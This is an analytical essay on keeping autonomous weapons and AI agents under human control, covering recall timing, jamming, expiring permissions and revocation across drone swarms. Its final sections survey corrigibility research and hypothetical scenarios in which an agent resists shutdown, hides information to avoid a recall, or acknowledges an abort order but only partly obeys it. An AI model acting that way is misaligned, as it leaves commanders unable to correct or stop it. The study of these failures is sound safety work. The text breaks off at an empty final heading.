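Burak Oktenli argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that if a system finishes an action before its human supervisor can intervene, the action was "in practice, taken without authority". The commander is responsible for the result without having made the decision. Oktenli proposes that the system pause before any high-stakes action and abort if authorisation has not arrived by the end of the pause.

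This is a good rule for a drone circling over a town, but it could be fatal for the ship in the first example, because failing to shoot is as irreversible as shooting. Oktenli also says that slowing machines to human speed would give the enemy an advantage. But if machines are to act at full speed with human approval, someone has to give that approval in advance.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Kate Devitt (2023) defends that kind of approval, comparing it to the instructions patients leave about their medical care in case they later cannot decide for themselves. Commanders would do all the careful thinking before the battle, when there is time, by studying the system at length in simulations and then writing an "advance control directive." In the simulations, designers would slow down fast systems so that people could work through each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as undersea patrol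 drones, so that people would not lose interest.

The comparison with patients is weaker than it looks because a patient accepts risks to his or her own body, while a commander accepts them largely on behalf of other people. A directive can also be wrong. People chose the Patriot software's broad description of an anti-radiation missile without any time pressure, and that description contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew.

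Even so, the example supports Devitt's view that the earlier decision matters most. In *The End of the Loop*, Major Jason DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, makes a related complaint about the vocabulary of loops. He points out that a driver using adaptive cruise control is "in the loop" if the process is defined as driving the car, but "on the loop" if it is defined as keeping a distance from the car ahead. The terms also don't specify how good the person's involvement has to be, and they draw attention away from the people who made decisions earlier.

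In law, Oktenli's claim is probably too strong. A commander who switches on a defensive system knowing that it will shoot at certain things has authorised those shots, just as a commander who fires a homing missile has authorised the strike. But Oktenli is right that a supervisor who had no time to object did not authorise an attack by staying silent. An army that defends an attack by citing a human on the loop should have to show that there was time for all four steps. If there was not, it has to defend the attack on the basis of the limits that people set beforehand.

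Those limits can also reduce how often a veto is needed. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues conclude in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020) that human control requires combining limits on the weapon, control of its environment, and live supervision. For Patriot, that could have meant a narrower description of enemy missiles, reserved corridors for returning aircraft, and a crew with a working link to headquarters. Any of these might have saved the Tornado, and the first two would have required no action from the crew in the final minute.

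### A five-second minimum

In 2026, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt.

The group argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that extra time helps noticeably up to about seven seconds. Its sources are a laboratory study of drivers taking over from automated cars and a Canadian report on identifying friendly forces. A driver looking at a road has a more familiar task than an operator looking at a radar symbol, so five seconds may well be too short. The group calls five seconds a conservative minimum that would not guarantee real oversight.

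In the ship example, the officer had just under seven seconds to notice and decide, so the ship could barely comply with the rule. If the radar detected the same missile at eight kilometres instead of ten, the officer would have less than four seconds and the ship would need the exemption. Such an exemption is unavoidable, but it probably covers Patriot, whose mistakes supply much of the group's evidence. The rule would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the RAF board estimated that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, 12 times the proposed minimum.

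The rule also does little for the operator with 50 proposals a minute. If each attack must wait five seconds but the waiting periods can overlap, about four attacks will be waiting at any moment, and the operator will still have an average of only 1.2 seconds for each. Congress would also have to limit how many attacks one person may supervise, to at most 12 a minute if each is to get five seconds of undivided attention.

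The proposal also needs to specify what happens when the five seconds end. The group wants human approval to become the normal requirement, but a minimum delay alone wouldn't achieve this, because a system could wait five seconds and then fire without approval. Oktenli's default of aborting would prevent that.

The rule would be most useful for attacks on targets that pose no immediate threat, such as a parked radar truck or a supply convoy. A loitering munition that has circled for an hour can usually wait another five seconds with little military disadvantage, and its operator might notice a bus in that time. The rule also requires a working link between the weapon and its operator, because without one nobody could stop the attack, however long the weapon waited.

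## What happens to delegated authority when the radio link fails?

Armies jam radio links to cut drones off from the people who control them. A drone that loses its link switches to its lost-link behaviour, which its makers programmed long before anyone could know why a commander might want to call it off. Unless the makers also programmed its permissions to change when the link fails, the drone keeps every permission it had at the last contact.

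An enemy jams a link by transmitting strong radio noise on the frequencies the drone uses, so that its receiver can no longer pick out the operator's signal. Kateryna Bondar describes two kinds of Russian jammer in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper based on dozens of interviews. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment by drowning out signals within 200 to 300 metres, while larger ones with their own generators cover much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones too, and a hill can block a signal without any jamming. Jamming also disrupts satellite navigation. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues report in *Mapping the MilTech War* (2026) that the accuracy of Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, fell from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

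Armies have responded to jamming with software that lets a drone finish its attack without a pilot. But the radio link that carried the pilot's steering would also have carried an order to stop, and the software replaces only the steering. Jamming therefore gives armies a strong reason to delegate more authority to their drones while removing their means of taking it back.

Some units keep the pilot in contact with the drone by using a fibre-optic cable instead of radio, which leaves the enemy no radio signal to jam. Fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). As long as the cable holds, the pilot can turn the drone away from its target. But the cable limits the drone's range, and Horowitz pointed out to Schneider that somebody might cut it.

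### Finishing the attack alone

Russia and Ukraine have both worked on drones that can recognise and follow an image of their target since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and marks it. With a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, which costs about $50 to $100, the pilot then flips one switch, and one algorithm tracks the target while another flies the drone. A competing system, VGI-9, lets the pilot make small corrections during the dive if the radio link still works, and continues without them if it doesn't. Kostiuk and colleagues write that pilots typically hand over control for the last few hundred metres, where jamming or terrain often cuts the link.

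Autonomous navigation seems to give a large military advantage. CSIS reports that it raised the share of successful attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so a unit might need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These estimates date from early 2025 and come from soldiers and companies, some of which make the software. They count any hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target as a success. Nobody appears to have estimated how many of the attacks a commander would have wanted to stop.

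The technology has spread since then. Ukraine bought nearly two million drones in 2024, of which 10,000 were AI-enhanced. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) reports that by November 2025 Ukraine had introduced dozens of such AI systems and put some of them in thousands of drones. The website Trench Art dates large-scale use on short-range drones to 2025 and on longer-range, fixed-wing drones to 2026. *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September 2026 General Dan Caine, the top US officer, cited drones that keep going "even when there's no GPS or the links are cut".

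How long the pilot is unable to recall the drone depends on how far from the target the pilot hands over control. A drone flying at 100 km/h crosses the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds. ZIR, a Ukrainian module described by CSIS, can operate on its own from up to three kilometres away, which takes almost two minutes at the same speed. If jamming lasts the whole way, a bus has much more time to arrive near the target, and the pilot can't call off the attack if it does.

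Ukraine says that a person must make every decision to strike. In most of these attacks a person does choose the target, but software can take over more of the choice. A pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that his system had learned to recognise motorcycles, cars and other objects, and would adjust to a car when he marked a point during the approach. Ukraine went further in June 2025, when it attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in trucks. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* reports Ukraine's account that when some of the drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. Bombers parked on an airfield are probably among the easier targets to delegate to software, because few civilians are likely to be near them.

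Losing the radio link is a much harder problem over a city. Kyiv uses separate jammers against satellite navigation and radio control. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* (2 December 2026), the presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says that Russia's self-guided Shahed attack drones now hit the city "practically 'at random'". Drone attacks on Kyiv that day killed at least nine people. Jamming may have kept many drones from reaching their intended targets, but a Russian operator could not have called one off by radio.

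### What the drone does next

Makers can program a drone to continue, circle, return, disarm or destroy itself when its link fails.

A drone that loses its radio link needs different permissions to keep flying and to keep attacking. VGI-9 has a "cruise control" mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed area. If the link returns on the other side, the pilot can look for a target or turn back. A drone that has already locked on to a target also keeps flying through the jamming, but it continues to the target and explodes.

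Circling, or loitering, postpones the decision until the link comes back. It also burns fuel and gives air defences more time to shoot the drone down, and an enemy can leave the jammer running. A drone that flies back the way it came is more likely to leave the jammed area, and its operator may then regain contact. It needs working navigation, enough fuel for the journey and somewhere to land. The enemy may also follow it back to its crew.

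A drone that disarms can no longer attack, but it still has to come down somewhere with its explosive, as a Harop does after an abort. Self-destruction prevents the enemy from capturing the drone and leaves less behind. But a brief fault in the link could destroy a working weapon, and the drone explodes wherever it is at the time, perhaps over a block of flats.

Designers can combine these responses. Over open country, a drone might hold its course for 30 seconds in case the fault is brief, climb to look for a signal, circle for five minutes and then fly to a safe area and disarm. That sequence would be useless if the link failed while the drone was diving at a missile launcher 200 metres away, because it would hit the launcher within a few seconds.

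### An order that has not arrived

A drone that loses its radio link while it has permission to attack cannot detect whether the commander later withdraws that permission, because its receiver picks up only noise either way. With the same inputs, its software will do the same thing in both cases. If it attacks, it will sometimes do so after the commander has forbidden it, and if it holds back, it will sometimes abandon an attack the commander still wants. Designers can choose between these mistakes, but better software cannot rule out both.

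*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes the same limit in computer networks. If a machine stays unreachable, no exchange of messages can guarantee that it receives notice of a change. It can still make a change scheduled before the link failed.

### Permission that runs out

An expiring authorisation uses this possibility. For a drone, it could work as follows:

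1. Before launch, the commander sets what the drone may attack, where, and until what time.
2. While the link works, a person can renew the permission. The control station then sends a digitally signed message with a later end time.
3. The drone's software checks the signature, so that an enemy cannot forge a renewal, and stores the new time.
4. Just before an attack, the software compares the end time with the drone's own clock.
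5. If the time has passed, the drone loses its permission to attack and does whatever its makers chose for that situation, such as flying to a safe area.

To revoke the permission, the commander sends an order and also stops renewing. If the order arrives, the permission ends at once. If jamming blocks it, the permission ends when the time runs out. Like the timer in a land mine, this works without a signal, but here a person can also extend the time or end it early while the link works. (It assumes that the drone cannot attack without passing the check, which may require hardware as well as software.)

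*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) applies the idea to AI software agents that create further agents to help them. Ordinary methods of revoking a credential need a connection to a central authority, so disconnected agents can keep working for minutes or hours after the operator has shut the system down. In the paper's scheme, an agent's credential stays valid only while its parent agent keeps sending a regular signal, the heartbeat. Whoever checks the credential needs only a stored key and a local clock. When the heartbeats stop, the agent's credential expires, and so do the credentials of all the agents below it.

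A heartbeat signal that a computer sends automatically proves that the computer is running, but not that a commander still wants the attack. A design for software agents on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, partly solves this problem. Its permissions last five minutes by default, and an agent can renew them only a limited number of times. A weapon could likewise renew its authority automatically a few times and then need a new decision from a person.

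Suppose a drone flies at 150 km/h with permission to attack for ten minutes. At minute two, the commander revokes the permission, but jamming blocks the message:

time left to act = 10 − 2 = 8 minutes

distance = 150 km/h × 8/60 h = 20 km

The drone may therefore attack for eight more minutes and fly another 20 kilometres. If nothing confines it to a smaller area, its next target could be anywhere in a circle of more than 1,200 square kilometres. If someone had renewed the permission for ten minutes just before the jamming began, the drone could have flown up to 25 kilometres.

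The number of unauthorised actions a system can take before a revocation arrives depends on how fast it acts as well as on the delay. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculates that a software agent performing 100 operations a second could complete about 6,000 unauthorised operations if the revocation took 60 seconds to reach it. A drone with a single warhead can attack only once in that time, but a group of 50 such drones could make 50 attacks.

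Shortening the permission to one minute would limit the drone's flight after a revocation to 2.5 kilometres, but any interruption longer than a minute would then disarm it. In the worst case, a drone can act on a withdrawn permission for exactly as long as it can stay armed without a radio link.

Choosing how long a permission should last is harder for long flights. Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a belt of Russian jammers along the border that is about 60 kilometres wide, according to CSIS. At 150 km/h the crossing takes 24 minutes, so a ten-minute permission would expire less than halfway across. A permission long enough for the whole crossing would let the drone fly up to 60 kilometres after a revocation. The drone could instead cross with permission only to navigate, as with VGI-9's cruise control, and receive permission to attack on the far side. This requires a working radio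 link there, which may be impossible deep inside Russia.

Permission can also end for reasons other than time. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal limits into machines, would have a system without communications follow its last stored rules, but only within bounds people set beforehand. A drone's bounds might include an area or a type of target as well as an end time. Such bounds would reduce the damage from an outdated order.

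### When permission may return

A failing link usually cuts in and out, for example as the drone moves or as an enemy switches a jammer on and off. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli asks what should happen when a loitering munition that has narrowed its permissions under jamming receives one clean position update. If the software restores full permission whenever a reading crosses back over its threshold, the munition may switch rapidly between being allowed and forbidden to attack. An enemy could time the interference to influence when the munition is allowed to attack.

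Oktenli therefore wants permissions to shrink at once but return only when the evidence for restoring them lasts. Engineers use a similar rule, called hysteresis, to stop machines from repeatedly switching on and off around a threshold. A heater, for example, might switch off at 21 degrees and come back on only when the room has cooled to 19.

His proposal has four parts. Before fielding a weapon, its makers would list what must be true for it to take each kind of action. Tracking a target might require only a working camera, while attacking it might also require an accurate position and a recent check that the target is what the operator thinks it is. Lawyers and commanders would see this list before anyone used the weapon.

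Next, the makers would write separate rules for losing and regaining permission. If any required condition failed, the weapon's permission would narrow immediately. Widening it again would require good readings over a period, confirmation from an independent source, new input from the operator, or some combination of these. "One clean frame" should not cancel 30 seconds of corrupted data. Oktenli does not set a single waiting time, because a ship's defences under a mass attack need a different rule from a munition circling near civilians.

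A restored permission would also be valid only while the evidence that justified it still held. If the munition regained permission to attack a particular truck and then lost track of that truck, it could not use the permission to attack another. The permission would also lapse if the munition's navigation or software changed before the attack.

Finally, testers would try to make the recovery rule fail by jamming the weapon in pulses and feeding it false signals. They would record its permissions throughout to see whether it regained any too early. The Pentagon already requires tests against electronic attack, but Oktenli says it does not yet explicitly require testers to measure the weapon's permissions over time. His article is a proposal and does not report any tests.

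### Could an enemy jam its way to safety?

The obvious objection is that an enemy who knew about the rule would jam continuously to create a safe zone. Oktenli replies that the enemy is jamming anyway, and that a weapon with full permission and poor information "converts uncertainty into permission" without defeating the jammer. He would have the weapon lose only the permissions whose conditions had failed, so it might still attack some kinds of target if several of its own sensors agreed.

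This reply is persuasive when jamming has damaged the information used to identify a target. It is less so when the weapon's cameras work perfectly and only the radio is dead, which is the situation a tank with a portable jammer creates. If the drone needs a live link to attack, the jammer protects the tank, and Ukraine loses most of the benefit of target lock. A drone that needs only its cameras can still hit the tank, but nobody can call it off. Oktenli includes the operator's status among the conditions that makers might require, so his scheme allows either choice without settling which to make.

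Slow recovery may even make a safe zone easier to maintain. Suppose a weapon needs 30 seconds of clean signal to regain permission to attack. An enemy could keep it disarmed indefinitely by jamming for one second in every 20. Oktenli notes that such pulses can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. The best answer is probably to let the operator restore permission with new input, which could get through during one of the 19-second gaps. The operator would then have to confirm the attack as well as the signal, since the commander may have withdrawn the order in the meantime.

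I would expect armies to accept some safe zones around schools and hospitals but very few around air-defence radars.

### Revocation across a group of drones

Drones that relay messages to one another can often get around a jammer, because a signal blocked on one path may arrive by another. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that Russia already links long-range attack drones in this way. Such a link can carry orders to stop as well as to attack. True swarms, in which large numbers of drones coordinate among themselves, are still experimental. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukrainian units using software from the company Swarmer typically fly three to eight drones at a time, and that unreliable communication is one of the main obstacles to larger groups.

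An order withdrawing the authority to attack has to reach every drone that holds it. If each of eight drones has a 90% chance of receiving the order, and the chances are independent, all eight will receive it only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). In practice the chances are not independent, because one jammer or one lost relay can cut off several drones together.

Liu and colleagues tested this kind of failure on 16 cloud servers. Two of the servers were each meant to pass revocations on to four gateways, which were programs that allowed or blocked an AI agent's requests to change files or databases. Both servers stored and acknowledged the revocation, but a deliberate fault kept one from passing it on, so 112 of 225 forbidden requests still took effect. The same thing happened in all 30 rounds, and again on a second set of servers. Once the researchers removed the fault and the revocation got through,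 no more forbidden requests took effect.

The researchers had assigned exactly 112 requests to the gateways they cut off, so that number does not estimate how often revocation fails. But a commander could face the same situation with two relay drones, each passing orders to four armed drones. The commander would see two acknowledgements while four drones went on attacking. Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only if every gateway confirms that it has applied the change and separate observations show no forbidden effects during a set period. A commander using the same standard would treat every silent drone as armed until its permission expired.

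Authority can also multiply as machines pass it on. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a software agent that may spend 100 units and creates two successors. If each inherits the full permission, they can spend 200 in total. Similarly, a lead drone with permission for one strike could turn it into two by copying its permission to two other drones. Zhu and Wang would instead divide the permission and check each action against a current central record just before it takes effect. An agent that cannot reach the record may not act. They proved that this prevents copying under stated assumptions, including that no action can bypass the check, and their software made the right decision in all 32 test cases. A drone following this rule, however, would have to stop its attack whenever jamming cut it off from the record.

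Deciding what should happen is harder when a drone has permission from more than one source. *VERA* (2026), a revocation scheme for AI agents that work across several organisations, keeps an agent active if one source withdraws its permission but another's still stands. This makes sense for office software, where one department's decision should not interrupt another's work, but it could be disastrous with weapons. If a brigade withdraws permission because civilians have entered a building, the drone should not use an older permission from the division to attack it. A military version would probably need to let any authorised commander veto an attack that the others still allow.

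A network that repairs itself can also undermine a revocation. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, imagine a delivery company run by AI agents, whose supervisor can close a region by withholding new routes. Over time, some agents learn to keep old routes and others to repair broken communication links. The next time the supervisor closes the region, deliveries continue along the stored routes, although every agent is doing its job. A group of drones might similarly keep attacking stored target coordinates after headquarters stops sending new ones. If headquarters cuts a relay to stop an attack, the repair software may treat the cut as a fault and route around it.

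Han and Boyle would put the authorisation check where the effect happens. In their example, no vehicle may leave without a current authorisation for its region, whatever route it has stored. More generally, they want the supervisor always to have at least one intervention that keeps the risk of a forbidden effect below a set limit and useful service above a set minimum. Grounding every drone would meet any limit on risk but provide no service. They propose that developers retest this before each update, because a group that was easy to restrict last month may now have another way to cause the forbidden effect.

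They also want to separate the right to restrict a system from the right to restore it, because stopping usually needs less evidence than restarting. A platoon leader might be able to suspend a drone group's attacks immediately, while only a higher headquarters could resume them. The drones could then pass a suspension to one another without waiting for headquarters. They would need to check its signature, since an enemy who could forge a signature could stop the whole group from attacking.

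Han and Boyle propose a research agenda but have not tested it. Liu and colleagues took measurements, but from servers on a working network where they controlled the only fault. An army could run a similar trial without live warheads by flying eight drones, jamming one relay, withdrawing permission and counting the mock attacks that follow.

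## Can an AI system fail to obey a recall?

A recall sent in good time can still fail in three ways. Jamming may block the link and keep the order from arriving. The system may receive the order but misread it. Or it may acknowledge the order, adjust its plan and carry on much as before.

Most of the weapons described so far can't fail in the last two ways. When an operator aborts a Harop attack, the munition receives a signal with a fixed meaning and runs a fixed response. A bug could keep the response from working, but the software can't reinterpret the signal or look for another way to the same target. An AI agent can do both. Agents are programs, usually built around a large language model, that take a goal in ordinary language, plan how to reach it, and use other software or machines to carry out the plan. They can also replan when circumstances change, including when someone orders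 them to stop.

### Where armed forces use AI agents

Armed forces seem to use agents far more for planning and proposing targets than inside weapons. In June 2026 the Pentagon said it was building a network of AI agents to inform commanders while people kept making the targeting decisions, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. An official added that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This can only refer to newer AI, since Patriot selects and strikes targets itself in automatic mode. Tucker reported in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) that one agent tool should give commanders new target options almost at once.

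A November 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, covers ten military and intelligence projects that mostly fit this division. According to a summary by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, the armed services are putting target-recognition software into armoured vehicles and uncrewed boats, while the agents support cyber operations and help small Marine units make decisions. The Marines want their agents to keep working when a unit loses contact with headquarters.

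CSIS says no country has fielded a drone that can take a goal, plan its own route, find a target and choose how to strike it, though Russia's V2U comes closest. The American company Scout AI has tested a similar system. Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, reports that a large model turned a typed command into a plan and passed parts of it to smaller models on a ground vehicle and its drones. One drone then blew up an unarmed truck without further human involvement. The company expected to need at least another year before the system was ready to deploy.

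The Pentagon may move in this direction too. The targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026 envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At least one AI developer has tried to keep its models out of weapons by offering them only through the cloud, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Cloud-only access makes it hard to build a model into a drone, but an army can still use the model's advice to choose what the drone attacks.

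When an agent only proposes targets, a person can still catch its failure to obey. Suppose a commander tells a planning agent to drop a warehouse from its list because families are sheltering there, and the agent deletes the warehouse but proposes the lorries parked against its wall. An attentive officer would notice, but one who receives 50 proposals a minute probably would not.

### Orders that a system misreads

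An AI system may misinterpret a recall given in ordinary language. If a commander tells a group of drones to "break off at the bridge", one may stop attacking the bridge while another continues its attack until it reaches the bridge.

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposal for governing military AI agents, adds that an enemy could cause such mistakes deliberately. Planted intelligence or false sensor data could change how an agent interprets a genuine order. A digital signature does not prevent this, because the order did come from the commander.

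Sahoo would test for misreadings before deployment. Operators would write typical instructions, including orders to abort, and record exactly what they meant by each. Testers would then compare these meanings with the agent's interpretations, in normal conditions and in ones they had manipulated. The interpretive alignment score is one minus the average distance between the intended and interpreted meanings, so a score of one means the agent understood every instruction perfectly and zero means it completely misread them all.

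An average score can hide the mistake that matters most. If an agent understands 19 instructions perfectly and completely misreads the twentieth, an order to abort, it scores 0.95. Sahoo treats that score as normal, using it as the starting point for the drones in an example. An army should probably test abort orders separately and fail any system that misreads one.

It could also send the abort order as a fixed code straight to each drone's flight controls, rather than in ordinary language that models have to interpret. When a recall passes through several models, as it might in a system like Scout AI's, each one could get it wrong. If three models in a row each pass on the right meaning 98% of the time, the order survives intact about 94% of the time (0.98³).

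### Why a system might understand an order and carry on

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explained how a machine could resist a shutdown even if no one had built it to preserve itself. Software that picks whichever plan scores highest on its goal will nearly always score higher if it keeps running, so it will tend to pick plans that avoid a shutdown.

"Corrigibility" calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction. Such a system must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it when it modifies itself or creates other agents. A lead drone that assigns tasks to other drones would therefore have to keep them recallable too.

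An obvious way to make an agent obey is to give it points for stopping when told to. Suppose a completed strike is worth 10 points and stopping on command is worth 2. The agent then does better if the command never comes, so it may favour a plan that prevents the command, for example by not reporting a bus that would lead the operator to call off the strike. If stopping is worth 15 points, the agent does better if the command comes, so it may do something alarming to provoke it. Soares and colleagues proved that, where such plans are available, a low enough reward for stopping favours plans that prevent the command and a high enough reward favours plans that provoke it.

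At 10 points the agent gains nothing either way. But an agent that is indifferent to the command also has no particular reason to keep its receiver working. Soares and colleagues were also skeptical of adding penalties for deception, because the agent would still gain from any trick the penalties failed to cover. They compared this to adding a refrigerating element to fix a toaster that burns bread.

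They found no design that met all their conditions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) later proved that no single reward function can satisfy all five of its criteria across a class of problems in which, among other things, the agent can tamper with its own rewards. The proof doesn't rule out corrigible weapons, since designers could keep obedience separate from the reward for the mission. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to rewrite any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts later changes to that goal.

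Some philosophers think the danger is overstated. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that an agent with some regard for what people want would treat a request to stop as evidence that something was wrong. A dog may likewise drop something it has found in the street when told to, even if it would rather eat it. But in tests, some leading AI models have acted against instructions to stop, though clearer instructions reduced or eliminated this behaviour.

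Thorstad expects an agent to comply more readily when a request is urgent and comes with good reasons. A recall in combat is urgent, but it may be only a few words over a bad radio link, with no reasons given.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a machine that would gain from leaving its off switch alone. In their model, the machine tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

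Suppose a drone's software estimates an 80% chance that an attack would be worth 10 to the commander and a 20% chance that it would cost 20, perhaps because the target is an ambulance. Switching off is worth zero. A perfect overseer would allow every good attack and stop every bad one, while a fallible overseer makes the wrong choice at some rate *e*:

acting at once = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

deferring to a perfect overseer = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

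deferring to a fallible overseer = 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

Deferring is therefore the better choice only if 8 − 12e is more than 4, meaning that the overseer is wrong less than a third of the time. The participants tested by Holbrook and colleagues would barely meet this condition when deciding alone, since they erred about 30% of the time, but not after a robot's disagreement raised their error rate to about half.

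The limit also depends on the machine's confidence. If the software puts the chance of a good attack at 95% instead of 80%, acting at once is worth 8.5, and deferring is better only if the overseer errs less than about 10% of the time. If the software is certain, deferring has no benefit. An enemy who feeds a drone convincing false evidence could therefore make it both more likely to attack the wrong target and less likely to accept correction.

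Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't regard every failure to defer to a human as a fault. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. But a commander recalling a weapon would not want its software to judge whether he or she was competent to give the order.

The fixed error rate in this example is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. In their model, an overseer who wrongly stopped 12% of the attacks worth 10 would wrongly allow only about 2% of those worth −20, and deferring would be worth about 7. That assumption seems too optimistic about people in combat. The Patriot crews of 2003 made their worst mistakes in the cases that mattered most, partly because they believed they had no time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removed that assumption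 about errors by solving the game for any pattern of human error and any beliefs the machine has.

Waiting also carries no penalty in the original game. But if half the good targets escape while the drone waits, deferring even to a perfect overseer is worth only 4, the same as acting at once. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the main results require human feedback to carry no penalty.

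Garber and colleagues dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In one example, an assistant checks a program that will delete files. The assistant knows which operating system the program suits, and the person knows which one the computer has. If the assistant always asks before running the program, the best expected payoff is 1. The payoff rises to 1.75 if it asks only about programs for the newer system, because those can crash an older computer, and runs the others without asking, because they do little harm. Even a perfectly helpful machine working with a perfectly rational person may therefore do best by sometimes acting without asking.

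A drone and its operator often have different information. The drone may have the better view of a vehicle, while the operator knows about the ceasefire. Giving the operator better information would not necessarily make the drone more likely to defer. Garber and colleagues found cases in which telling the person more, or letting the person and the machine exchange a limited amount of information, made the machine defer less.

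The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the machine is already trying to serve the person's aims. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that programmers' errors in describing those aims can remove the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown order. This is a problem for weapons because faulty software is one of the main reasons to recall them.

An army would probably do better with a recall that takes effect without the agent deciding whether to obey it. Commanders would sometimes stop good attacks by mistake, but they already accept that risk when they order a human gunner to cease fire.

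### Measuring control during a mission

An agent that passed every test before deployment may still become harder to correct after hours of working with bad information. Sahoo would therefore measure how well people control it while it operates, starting with the correction impact ratio:

correction impact ratio = actual change in behaviour ÷ change the operator intended

A ratio of 1 means the order had its full effect, and a ratio near 0 means the agent received the order but carried on almost as before. Sahoo would certify only systems that reach 0.9 for large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and 0.6 for moderate ones.

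The ratio suits surveillance better than attack. A drone that moves 90% of its camera time away from a house has mostly obeyed an order to leave the house alone, but a drone that swerves most of the distance needed to miss the house and still hits it has not obeyed in any useful sense.

Sahoo also proposes an irreversibility budget, because an agent can commit its users to something through many small steps that each seem harmless. Each action gets a score from 0, for actions like reading a database, to 1, for actions nobody can undo, such as transmitting permission to release a weapon. The software adds up the scores, and the agent must pause for new human authorisation when the total reaches a limit the commander sets.

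In Sahoo's example, each drone has a budget of 5, so it could transmit five weapon-release permissions before it had to pause. Even a budget of 1 would allow one permission, because the rule checks the total after the action. For lethal acts, the software would have to check whether the next action would exceed the budget and, if so, request approval before taking it.

The control quality score combines six measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

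- how well the agent interprets instructions
- how far its behaviour changes after a correction
- how closely its beliefs match the operator's
- how much of its irreversibility budget remains
- how recently the agent and operator compared their understanding of the situation
- what share of the group is responding and following orders

The overall score is the lowest of the six, so one bad result lowers it even if the other five are good. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally, and between 0.6 and 0.8 people watch it more closely. Below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4, they may do little more than hold position and protect themselves, and below 0.2 they go into a safe state, for example by returning to base. Sahoo would impose these limits from outside the agent, so that it could not plan its way around them.

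Sahoo illustrates the framework with a hypothetical scenario, so the numbers are not measurements. Eight surveillance drones are watching a contested river crossing, and the score starts at 0.92. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data suggesting a valuable target nearby. Three drones accept the data, their beliefs diverge from the operator's, and the score falls to 0.64.

Five minutes later, the commander tells the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply. The third, which has gathered the most false evidence, acknowledges the order but redirects only 40% of its sensor time. The score falls to 0.58, and all eight drones lose permission to take irreversible actions. The commander then resets the third drone's beliefs about the target and has it rebuild them from sources the operator has verified. By minute 45, the score is back to 0.86.

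The score fell to 0.58, below 0.6, because of the gap between the drone's beliefs and the operator's, not because the drone disobeyed. The drone's correction impact ratio was 0.4, which Sahoo divides by the required 0.6 to get 0.67. Had the gap in beliefs been smaller, a drone that ignored more than half of an order would have kept all its permissions. The share of drones following orders also stays at 1.0 throughout, although by Sahoo's definition it should have dropped to seven out of eight. The scenario shows how the measures fit together, but Sahoo acknowledges that they still need calibrating on real systems.

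The drones in the scenario were also only watching. Five minutes passed between the deception and the commander's correction, and another five passed before the reset. An attack drone flying at 150 km/h covers 12.5 kilometres in five minutes.

An enemy might attack the score. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance" and gives the example of false data that lowers the score until the drones restrict themselves, much as a jammer might disarm a drone that needs a live link. Keeping the thresholds secret and varying them within approved limits would make such an attack harder, but the commander would also find it harder to predict when the drones will stop working.

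### Weapons that refuse orders

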